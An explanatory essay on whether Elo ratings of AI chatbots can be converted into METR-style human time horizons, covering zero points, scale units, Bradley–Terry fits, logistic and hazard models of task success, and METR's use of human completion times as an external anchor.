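# Elo ratings and human time horizons: what fixes their zero points, and whether one can be converted into the other

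## What fixes the zero of a rating and of a time horizon

Elo ratings and time horizons are two measures of how capable an AI model is. For Elo ratings, a judge compares the work of two models and picks the better, and a formula turns thousands of these judgments into ratings. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system for chess players, and AI researchers adopted it for chatbots. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, with length measured by timing people on the same tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in 2025.

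Elo ratings and time horizons have both risen as models have improved, which raises the question of how many rating points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. Any conversion depends on the size of each scale's unit and on what fixes its zero point. The zero point is easy to overlook, because a rating of 1200 looks like an amount counted up from nothing.

### Ratings

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the site's first ranking, after about a week and 4,700 votes. Of the nine models ranked, vicuna-13b came first with a rating of 1169, koala-13b second with 1082, and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b last with 858.

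Such numbers get their meaning from a formula for the chance of winning. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The 400 in the Elo formula sets the size of the unit. In *Elo Uncovered* (2023), Boubdir, Kim and colleagues explain that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and that equal ratings mean even odds. Vicuna's lead of 87 points over koala gives it a 62% chance of winning, and its lead of 311 points over the last-placed model gives it an 86% chance.

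If 1000 were added to all nine ratings, vicuna would have 2169 and koala 2082, but vicuna's lead would still be 87 points and its predicted chance of beating koala still 62%. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction. This property is called shift invariance. Because of it, no number of votes can determine whether vicuna's rating should be 1169 or 2169, so someone has to choose.

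Researchers set the starting or average rating at different values. The nine ratings in the first Arena list average 999, about what we would expect if every model started at 1000. Boubdir and colleagues started their models at 1400. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a paper on rating models with automated judges, centres its list on 1500 and notes that only differences between ratings are meaningful. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which rates models through games between the things they build, holds the average at exactly 1000. An average model's rating can therefore be 500 points higher on one list than on another, even though its abilities are the same.

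How the zero point gets into a list depends on how the analyst calculates the ratings. Elo's own method goes game by game. After each contest, A's rating changes by

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E_A$ is the chance of winning that the first formula gave beforehand, and $K$ sets the size of the step. Chess federations have commonly used a $K$ of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. With $K = 32$, if two models at 1400 meet, the winner goes to 1416 and the loser to 1384. Had the winner been a 10-to-1 outsider, it would have gained 29 points instead of 16. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so the total in the pool (the set of models whose comparisons with one another produce the list) stays where the starting values put it. In a fixed pool, those starting values are the zero point.

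With the game-by-game method, the ratings depend on the order of the games. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 results between two models and then reshuffled them into many different orders. When one model won 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. When its true chance of winning was close to 50%, a single ordering could put the weaker model on top, and the ratings settled down only after averaging over at least 100 orderings. The order of a chess player's games carries some information, since players get better or worse over a career, but a given version of an AI model mostly doesn't change, so the order of its games is just noise.

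A Bradley–Terry fit avoids the problem by using the whole record of games at once. It takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each model has a positive strength $s$, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

In a reply to Jacob Hilton's post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares this to drawing a ticket from a hat. Each player puts in tickets of its own colour, and one ticket drawn at random decides the winner. A model with twice as many tickets as its opponent has 2 to 1 odds of winning. A computer then looks for the strengths that make the recorded results, taken together, most probable.

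Elo updates and the Bradley–Terry fit estimate the same quantities, since setting $R = \text{constant} + 400 \log_{10} s$ turns the Bradley–Terry formula into the Elo formula. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) describes Elo's update as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step, meaning that each game moves the ratings slightly towards values that would have made its result more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends the Bradley–Terry fit over Elo updates whenever the full history of games is available, and Chatbot Arena later switched to a Bradley–Terry fit.

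The fit does not set the zero point of the ratings. Multiplying every strength by ten adds 400 to every rating but leaves the ratios between strengths, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. The analyst has to set the zero point by a separate rule. *ArtifactArena* pulls every rating mildly towards 1000, which makes the average rating in each fit exactly 1000. The pull also keeps the ratings finite. Without it, a model that had lost every game would get a strength of zero and a rating of minus infinity.

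### Time horizons

Measuring a time horizon requires a set of tasks and the time each one takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longest, writing custom graphics-chip code that makes a financial testing tool run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. METR paid people, called baseliners, to attempt tasks, and timed more than 800 attempts. For most tasks the human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours. Where METR had no usable attempts, its researchers estimated the time.

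Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the analysts fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time of the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted separately for each model. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. The slope $\beta$ describes how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

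Take an invented model for which the fit gives the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) as $3.6 - 0.6 \log_2 t$, with $t$ in minutes. Its predicted success rates look like this:

| Human time of task | Log-odds | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 3.6 | 97% |
| 4 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
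| 4 hours 16 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |
| 17 hours 4 minutes | −2.4 | 8% |

The time horizon is 64 minutes, the point where the log-odds cross zero. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1, which here is about 13 minutes. That is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found a gap of four to six times in real models. The slope is also realistic, since METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks. At that slope, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8. On some other benchmarks, the slope is so shallow that human time hardly predicts success, and METR leaves those time horizons out of its main analysis.

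Real fits have this form. When Hilton reran METR's code, the line for OpenAI's o1 model had an intercept of 2.70 and a slope of 0.51. Dividing the intercept by the slope gives 5.29, and two to the power 5.29 is 39, which matches the time horizon of 39 minutes Kwa and colleagues report for o1.

A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time for which a model can work on its own, and adds that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of solving a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved a third of the tasks of about that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

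On the 2025 tasks, time horizons ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Longer time horizons are harder to measure. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

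Suppose METR had timed people who needed exactly twice as long for every task. Every $t$ would double, and so would every fitted $h$. The difference $\log h - \log t$ would stay the same, and so would every predicted success rate. A record of which tasks a model solved therefore can't determine the level of its time horizon, just as a record of votes can't determine the level of a rating. The level of a rating is set by convention, whereas METR sets the level of the time horizon using times measured from particular people. Kwa and colleagues note that a time horizon is always relative to a set of tasks and to the skill and context of the baseliners.

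ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which is how long the frontier takes to double its time horizon, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore much more certain than the level of the time horizons, as one would expect when the uncertainty is mostly about a zero point.

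### Interval and ratio scales

Temperature is the standard example of why the zero point matters. Celsius is an interval scale, which means that differences on it can be compared. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. Kelvin is a ratio scale, which means that it has a true zero, in this case absolute zero, so "twice as hot" has a meaning. In kelvins, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293, a ratio of 1.04.

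Gregory Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, applies this distinction to measures of AI. Elo ratings, like Celsius temperatures, have an arbitrary zero, so if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen has twice an amateur's rating, that doesn't make him twice as good. Bradley–Terry strengths do have a true zero, since a player of strength zero loses to everybody, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent. But their unit is arbitrary, because multiplying every player's strength by the same positive number leaves the odds unchanged. Taking logarithms turns that free multiplier into a free constant to add, and moves the true zero to minus infinity.

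Time horizons come in the same two forms. A time horizon in minutes appears to have a true zero and meaningful ratios. Its logarithm has neither, since $\log_2 h = 0$ means a time horizon of one minute, and would mean one hour if METR counted in hours. An Elo rating therefore corresponds naturally to the logarithm of the time horizon, and a Bradley–Terry strength to the time horizon itself. If Elo ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, plotting them against minutes would produce a curve, because Elo is an additive scale and minutes are a multiplicative one.

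Lewis also worries that neither scale measures capability in any deeper sense. A model that beats another at coding contests with odds of 1000 to 1 need not be a thousand times better at coding. That may well be right, but a conversion can work even if neither scale truly measures capability, as long as equal steps on one correspond to equal steps on the other.

### The conversion and its two constants

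If equal steps do match, the rule connecting the scales is a straight line:

$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{R}{c}$$

The constant $c$ is the number of rating points per doubling of the time horizon. The constant $a$ is the offset between the two zero points. It is the log horizon that a model with a rating of zero would have, though there may be no such model.

Suppose $a = -4$ and $c = 120$, with time in minutes. A model rated 1200 then has $\log_2 h = -4 + 10 = 6$, so its time horizon is 64 minutes. A model rated 1320 has a time horizon of 128 minutes. The table gives the constants that keep the rule correct after various changes to the scales, while the models stay the same.

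| Change | New $a$ | New $c$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add 500 points to every rating | −8.17 | 120 |
| Time people who need twice as long for every task | −3 | 120 |
| Let 200 points, instead of 400, stand for odds of 10 to 1 | −4 | 60 |
| Time people who need $t^{1.5}$ minutes where the first group needed $t$ | −6 | 80 |

The first two changes each shift a different zero point, and they change only $a$. The other two stretch a scale, which changes $c$. A stretch can also change $a$, as in the last row, because $a$ describes a point on the scale being stretched.

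A scale can stretch even if no one changes its formula. If one vote in five were random, one model's true lead of 400 points over another would look like about 270, and a conversion fitted to clean votes would understate how far apart their time horizons are. The last row describes a similar stretch in human times, where a second group matches the first on one-minute tasks but falls further behind as tasks get longer. ErnestScribbler describes a possible related bias as the only one that the available data could not test. If METR's stronger baseliners tended to get the harder tasks, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

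Shifts are easy to correct in practice. One model with a known score before and after the change is enough to reset $a$, provided that $c$ has not changed. Resetting both constants takes at least two such models with different scores, and checking whether the relation is a straight line takes at least three.

The value of $c$ may vary with the time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The estimated relation was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If ratings follow the same underlying difficulty, $c$ is small in the flat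 stretch and larger above it, and any single value is an average over the range of tasks used to estimate it.

Whether a fixed rule can convert ratings into time horizons depends on which of $a$ and $c$, if either, stays the same when the pool of models changes, when METR times different people, or when new tasks replace old ones. Hilton's proposal is the most favourable to a fixed rule, since it treats a task's length as its Bradley–Terry strength, which would make a doubling worth about 120 rating points in any pool. The method of Kwa and colleagues suggests that human time determines how hard a task is before any model attempts it, so that time horizons have an anchor outside the models and ratings do not. Lewis argues that a task's duration exists only relative to whoever attempts it, so a conversion links two scales that can both shift.

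## The case that task length is itself a rating, with one fixed conversion

In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton argues that a task's length is already a rating, which would imply a fixed conversion between time horizons and Elo ratings. On this view, tasks and models are both players, a model beats a task by completing it, and longer tasks are stronger players.

### The highest number wins

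A long task has more parts than a short one, so it is more likely to contain a particularly hard part. As a crude approximation, Hilton treats a task as exactly as hard as its hardest part. To turn this into a contest, we draw $n_T$ random numbers for the task and $n_M$ for the model, all from the same distribution. The model completes the task if its highest number beats the task's highest.

There are $n_M + n_T$ numbers in all, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The model holds $n_M$ of them, so

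$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{n_M}{n_M + n_T}$$

With 30 draws for the model and 10 for the task, the chance of success is 30/(30 + 10), or 75%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with tasks treated as players, and it holds whichever distribution the numbers come from, as long as ties are impossible.

Time enters through an assumption, that the number of draws for a task is proportional to its human time. Write $n_T = kt$, where $k$ is the number of draws per minute, and $n_M = kh$. The $k$ cancels:

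$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{h}{h + t} = \sigma(\log h - \log t)$$

This is METR's curve with the slope $\beta$ set to 1 and $h$ as the time horizon. The time horizon would then be a Bradley–Terry strength, and its logarithm would be an Elo rating in different units.

A model with twice the time horizon of another has twice as many draws. If the two drew against each other, it would win two times in three, which is odds of 2 to 1. Elo's formula gives 400 points to each factor of ten in the odds, so

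$$c = 400 \log_{10} 2 \approx 120$$

The same figure comes out if the two models never draw against each other but attempt the same task independently. Count only the occasions when one succeeds and the other fails. The odds that it was A that succeeded are

$$\frac{h_A}{h_A + t}\cdot\frac{t}{h_B + t} \;:\; \frac{h_B}{h_B + t}\cdot\frac{t}{h_A + t} \;=\; h_A : h_B$$

The odds don't depend on the length of the task, so doubling the time horizon gives odds of 2 to 1 whether the task takes a minute or a week.

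### The result from Hex

The idea of counting draws came from a study of the board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 neural networks with different amounts of compute and played some 2,800 saved versions against one another, with 1,024 matches per pair. In the range where extra compute helped, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had told Jones of a toy contest with the same result, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. Jones speculated that Hex players might have a pool of strategies proportional to their compute, but with evidence from only one game, went no further than calling the agreement between the two results serendipity.

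The match was also loose. Jones's fitted line rises by 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which is about 150 points per doubling, or a win rate of 70%. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago. In both games a player's strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, so a doubling adds only 66 points, for a win rate of 59%. The toy contest requires a power of 1, and Neumann and Gros put the power for Hex at about 1.3. They could not explain why the games differ.

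These results concern compute rather than human time, so they don't contradict a figure of 120 points per doubling of the time horizon. They do weaken the analogy behind it, because although strength grows as a power of compute in all three games, the exponent differs from the one that counting draws would give.

### The slopes in METR's data

If the argument holds for time horizons, the slope $\beta$ in METR's data should be close to 1 for every model, or at least about the same for all of them. Hilton reran METR's code and got slopes for 14 models and for the human baseliners. The last column below shows some of these slopes multiplied by 120, which gives the points per doubling if the slope is exactly right.

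| | Slope | Points per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | 1 | 120 |
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 85 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.01 | 122 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.13 | 136 |
| Human baseliners | 0.56 | 67 |

GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 have the most extreme slopes among the models, and the range between them is fairly narrow for models whose time horizons run from two seconds to about an hour. But the average slope is 0.86, and 12 of the 14 are below 1.

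Hilton's explanation is that human times are noisy measurements of $n_T$, and noise flattens the curve. Some tasks listed at one hour really take 20 minutes and others take three hours, so the success rate on "one-hour tasks" averages high and low chances, and it falls more slowly as the listed time grows. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts about 80% of individual baseliners' times within a factor of three of the true value, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Errors that large would reduce a true slope of 1 to roughly 0.9 for tasks timed once and 0.85 for estimated ones, which is enough to account for most of the shortfall. A mistake in METR's code also made every curve slightly too shallow until METR corrected it in March 2026.

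Scatter from sources other than timing noise would have the same effect. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer. Moss treated the listed times as exact, so this figure includes both timing errors and real differences between tasks. Scatter this large is more than enough to produce slopes like Hilton's.

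The conversion depends on whether the low slopes come from scatter. If they are low because tasks are randomly harder or easier than their length suggests, a model with twice the draws still has twice the time horizon, and doubling the time horizon is still worth 120 points. But perhaps the hardest part of a task grows more slowly than the task does, so that $n_T$ is proportional to $t^{0.86}$. Then the slope would be 0.86 even with perfect timings, and doubling the time horizon would be worth about 104 points. We can't distinguish these two cases from the slopes alone.

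The weaker prediction, that models share a slope, has better evidence. METR predicted the results on each family of similar tasks from the results on the others, and a single slope for all models predicted better than a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and found the same on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. This doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, since they could differ by too little to estimate reliably enough to improve the predictions.

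More recent models fit a fixed conversion less well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports slopes on METR's newer task suite ranging from 1.01 for Gemini 3 Pro down to 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the three models with the longest time horizons have the three lowest slopes. If that trend is real, a doubling of task length is worth fewer points as models improve, and no fixed conversion can last. But it may well be an artefact, because a few failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the curve became much steeper and the time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The slope also depends on the tasks. Zhao gives GPT-5 a slope of 1.11 on the older suite and 0.79 on the newer one.

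METR's human curve pools many people, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that pooling people of different ability would by itself make the curve fall more slowly. This may partly explain the slope of 0.56 for people, which otherwise looks like the clearest failure of a fixed conversion, since the conversion should treat a person like any other player.

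### Ord's reply

In a reply to *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Toby Ord agrees that Bradley–Terry strengths are the natural way to describe noisy contests and calls Elo inferior. Elo takes the logarithm to base 10, multiplies by 400 and adds about 1200, which Ord counts as three arbitrary constants. Linear progress in Elo is therefore exponential progress in the underlying strength. The figure of 120 depends on the base 10 and the 400. Without them, Hilton's claim is that doubling the time horizon doubles the odds.

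A straight line between ratings and log horizons can also be derived without the draws argument. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) classes both game performance and time horizons as measures that grow as a power of compute. If strength grows as compute to the power $p$ and the time horizon as compute to the power $q$, ratings rise in a straight line with the log horizon, and $c = 120\,p/q$. Under the draws argument, the two powers are also equal.

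Ord finds it odd to compare only the highest numbers. It would be more natural, Ord suggests, for a model to face a gauntlet in which it has to get through every part of the task. If each minute of human time carries the same risk of failure, then

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is the constant-hazard account that Ord had proposed earlier. The time horizon works like a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

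Hilton's curve differs from Ord's because the model in Hilton's contest draws a new number for each task. If the model drew one number and kept it for every task, it would have the same chance of beating each part, and the result would be Ord's curve.

The difference is large for the conversion, though, because under a constant hazard there would be no single number of Elo points per doubling of the time horizon, even with the same models, people and tasks. Doubling a model's horizon would turn a success rate of $P$ into $\sqrt{P}$, which multiplies the odds of success by $1 + 1/\sqrt{P}$. That adds 125 points if the model's initial success rate on a task is 90%, 153 points if it is 50%, and 248 points if it is 10%.

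The evidence has since gone against a constant hazard, which implies that the 50% horizon is about three times as long as the 80% horizon. Hilton's argument implies a ratio of four. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six in the models they tested, and Zhao's slopes imply about eight for GPT-5.2 and ten for Claude Opus 4.6. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves, which allow the risk of failure to rise or fall as a task goes on, and found that the risk falls for every model. This result persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

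This doesn't establish Hilton's curve. In Hamilton's comparison, the logistic curve fitted better for seven models and the Weibull curve for another seven. A Weibull curve doesn't give a fixed number of points per doubling either. The logistic and Weibull curves nearly coincide around 50% success but diverge at the extremes. According to Ord, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve.

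Even a perfect logistic fit would not show that success is decided by anything like drawing numbers. Zhao proves that a logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less can arise when each task has a constant hazard, as long as the hazard varies between tasks. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects many other derivations of the same formula.

Results from repeated attempts suggest that the model and the task don't literally make new random draws on each attempt. If they did, eight attempts at a task near a model's time horizon would all have the same outcome less than 1% of the time. Across all models and tasks in METR's data, including easy and hard tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of attempts were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Most of the randomness seems to come from which task is paired with which model.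 A conversion only requires average success rates to follow the formula, which they can do even if the explanation based on random draws is wrong.

### The missing offset

The number of draws per minute, $k$, cancelled out of the formula for success. It comes back as soon as we try to turn a rating into minutes. A rating list gives each model $R = R_0 + 400 \log_{10} n_M$, where $R_0$ is whatever constant the list's makers chose. Putting in $n_M = kh$ and solving for the time horizon gives

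$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{R}{120}, \qquad a = -\frac{R_0 + 400 \log_{10} k}{120}$$

Nothing in the argument determines $k$. If it were twice as large, every task and every model would have twice as many draws, but the predicted results would not change. If two models are 240 points apart, the argument implies that one has four times the time horizon of the other, but their horizons could be 10 and 40 minutes or 2 and 8 hours.

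Jones had a similar problem in Hex, and fixed the zero point by setting perfect play to zero. To do this, Jones played the best of the trained networks against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine.

Timed tasks could serve the same purpose for models. A task that takes a person one hour would count as an opponent of known length, and a model that completed such tasks half the time would have a one-hour time horizon. But Chatbot Arena doesn't match models against timed tasks, because visitors bring their own questions and nobody has timed a person on them. The offset therefore has to come from models that have both a rating and a measured time horizon. One such model is enough if each doubling of the time horizon is worth 120 points.

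The figure of 120 points per doubling of time horizon also depends on how visitors vote when neither model has clearly done better. Suppose model A has a time horizon of two hours and model B of one hour, and a visitor sets a task that would take a person one minute. By Hilton's formula, there is about a 98% chance that both models complete it. If visitors choose at random whenever both succeed or both fail, A wins 50.4% of the votes, a lead of 3 points. Even on an 85-minute task, where their success rates differ most, A leads by only 60 points. But visitors may still prefer one answer when both models succeed or both fail, and if they favour A by two to one in those cases, the lead is 120 points again. This could be checked on models that have both an Elo rating and a measured time horizon.

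Researchers who have linked a scale of ability or difficulty to minutes have measured the link. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from its results, using human times to help determine how hard each task was. They then shifted and stretched the ability scale to fit METR's log horizons as closely as possible. The fit was almost perfect, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, but both sets of numbers came from the same tasks and human times. *BRIDGE* (2026) derives task difficulty from models' results and then calibrates that scale against the times people took.

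## The case that human time anchors AI scores outside the models

Hilton's argument does not determine the offset between the two zero points. METR's researchers start with the zero point, by measuring models against the time humans take to complete tasks, which does not depend on which models are included.

### Why METR chose human time

AI researchers usually track progress with benchmarks, which are collections of questions or tasks. A new benchmark is hard for current models, but models improve until nearly all of them get full marks, and researchers then need a harder one. Kwa and colleagues argue that this now happens so quickly that no single benchmark can compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. Scores from different benchmarks have no common unit, so 60% on an easy one can't be directly compared with 20% on a hard one.

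METR researcher David Rein said in a 2025 podcast interview (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that the project began as a search for a y-axis that could cover many years of AI progress. Human time can serve as one because almost any task can be measured by how long it takes people. The language questions of the 2010s take a few seconds, and hard programming tasks take hours.

The host, Daniel Filan, asked why METR had not used another measure of difficulty, such as a rating out of ten, the years of education a task requires, the share of people who succeed at it, or an Elo rating where the task is a contest. Rein said that METR had not tried everything, but that the share of people who succeed depends heavily on who makes the attempt. Filan replied that completion time does too. Rein answered that failures are hard to interpret, because METR may have picked someone who had never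 used the necessary tool, or the person may have got bored or given up to move on to better-paid tasks. A success shows that someone did the task in a certain amount of time. This is a good reason to prefer successes to failures, but it only partly answers Filan, since another person might have succeeded in half the time.

Filan also worried that time hides differences in difficulty. A simple differential equation may take people who can solve it about as long as multiplying 67 by 34 takes other people, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein saw this as an advantage because other benchmarks already test expertise, and models do well on them. In 2025, models could solve olympiad mathematics problems and still fail at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Timing people who already have the expertise should give a measure closer to the number of steps in a task, which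 METR had tried to count directly without much success.

Rein also had doubts about using the market price of the work, because it would count expertise again. Just before calculators arrived, multiplying ten-digit numbers was skilled labour, and anyone judging by the skill it took would have expected machines to take a long time to learn it.

### Why other models don't affect the result

METR adapted its method from item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

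$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a student on one side and a question on the other, so all the abilities and difficulties can shift together, just as ratings can.

Kwa and colleagues replace the difficulty with the logarithm of human time. This stops the difficulties, and therefore the abilities, from shifting, and each ability becomes the logarithm of a time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian call this "anchoring capability in an external scale" and consider it METR's key idea. They contrast it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI that also uses item-response theory but has no external scale. The index can combine many benchmarks, including ones without human times, but its numbers are harder to interpret.

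The anchor also makes each model's result independent of the others. To fit the curves, a computer looks for the time horizons and slopes that maximise

$$\sum_{m}\sum_{i} w_i\big[s_{mi}\log p_{mi} + (1-s_{mi})\log(1-p_{mi})\big]$$

where $s_{mi}$ is the share of attempts in which model $m$ completed task $i$, $p_{mi}$ is the share that its curve predicts, and $w_i$ gives less weight to tasks with many near-copies. The terms for o1 contain o1's time horizon and slope and nobody else's. As Alex Barry of METR points out, the computer can therefore fit each model separately. If METR deleted the results of every other model, o1's time horizon would still be 39 minutes. In a Bradley–Terry fit, every vote involves two models, so no rating stands alone in this way.

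Models could still influence the scale if METR chose tasks by looking at which ones models failed. For its shortest tasks, METR avoided this by writing all 71 candidates before running any model on them. It then dropped five because more than one baseliner had failed them. Human performance also sets the pass mark for METR's machine-learning research tasks. METR gives these tasks a fixed length of eight hours, and a model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

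GPT-2 is a small exception, because its score depends partly on another model's results. METR could not run GPT-2 in the software it used for longer tasks, so it entered zeros for those tasks because the much stronger GPT-3 had scored zero. Leaving those zeros out makes almost no difference.

The models do share the same tasks, so if METR happened to pick one-hour tasks that are easy for AI, every model's time horizon would be too long. Kwa and colleagues report that errors in the time horizons are strongly correlated for this reason.

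### What happens when models share a slope

If the fit uses one slope for all models, each model's time horizon again depends on the other models' results. Barry arrived at this fit while correcting a mistake in METR's method, a penalty that made the curves too shallow by pulling every slope towards zero. Barry saw no good reason for the penalty, but thought it might make sense to pull slopes towards their average, because a slope estimated from one model's results is noisy. Predictions improved as the pull got stronger, and a single slope, the limit of this process, did better than every other fit Barry tried.

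With a single slope, the sum no longer splits into separate parts. Adding or removing a model changes the slope, which changes the other time horizons. How much they change depends on where a model stands relative to the tasks. Once the slope is set, the computer chooses the time horizon that makes the predicted number of successes equal the actual number. Suppose a suite's tasks run from 1 minute to 17 hours, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale:

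| Share of attempts that succeed | Time horizon at slope 0.60 | At slope 0.61 | At slope 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 32 min | 32 min | 32 min |
| 83% | 8 h 32 min | 8 h 23 min | 6 h 39 min |

A model's time horizon depends slightly on the other models. The first model is in the middle of the range, where the slope makes no difference. The second is near the top, where there are few longer tasks to constrain its curve. If 20 models share a slope of 0.60 and one with a slope of 0.40 drops out, the shared slope rises to roughly 0.61, and the second model's time horizon falls by nine minutes, or about 2%.

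Switching from separate slopes to a shared one can matter much more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes in METR's standard fit and about 8 hours 20 minutes with a shared slope. Barry's work suggests that this gap comes mostly from errors in the human times, rather than from other models distorting the result. Barry added random errors to the times, watched how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated back to what it would be with no errors. This correction cut the standard result by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and the shared-slope result by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes.

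After the correction, the two methods nearly agree. Most of the original gap probably came from noise that distorted Opus 4.6's own curve, and sharing a slope seems to have protected against it. But the correction is very uncertain. When Barry added as much error as the data probably already contained, the time horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%.

The zero point stays the same when models share a slope, because a one-hour task is still a one-hour task. But the other models' results then affect how far a model's 80% horizon lies below its 50% horizon. For the model with a 32-minute time horizon, raising the slope from 0.60 to 0.80 would raise the 80% horizon from about 6 minutes to about 10. Nguyen and Fithian give the models' results more influence by using them all together to estimate how difficulty rises with human time.

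Converting ratings into time horizons therefore involves a trade-off. If each model has its own slope, its time horizon doesn't depend on the other models, but the number of rating points per doubling varies between models if we take the slopes at face value, as Hilton's argument does. A shared slope gives all the models the same number, about 104 points per doubling at a slope of 0.60, but that number depends partly on which models are included.

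### The Lexile Framework for Reading

Nguyen and Fithian point to a precedent in education, the Lexile Framework for Reading, which Jack Stenner and colleagues developed to put readers and texts on one scale. Many reading tests compare children only with the others who took the test. If zero is the average score, the same answers can put a child above zero in a weak class and below zero in a strong one. Rating lists that set the average model to 1000 work the same way.

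*Objectivity, Units of Measurement and Zeroes* (Stenner, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of objectivity. A scale has local objectivity if the difference between two people's scores doesn't depend on which questions they answered or who else took the test. It has general objectivity if each person's own score doesn't depend on them either. Elo ratings can have at most local objectivity, because their zero point is a convention. METR's method is an attempt at general objectivity.

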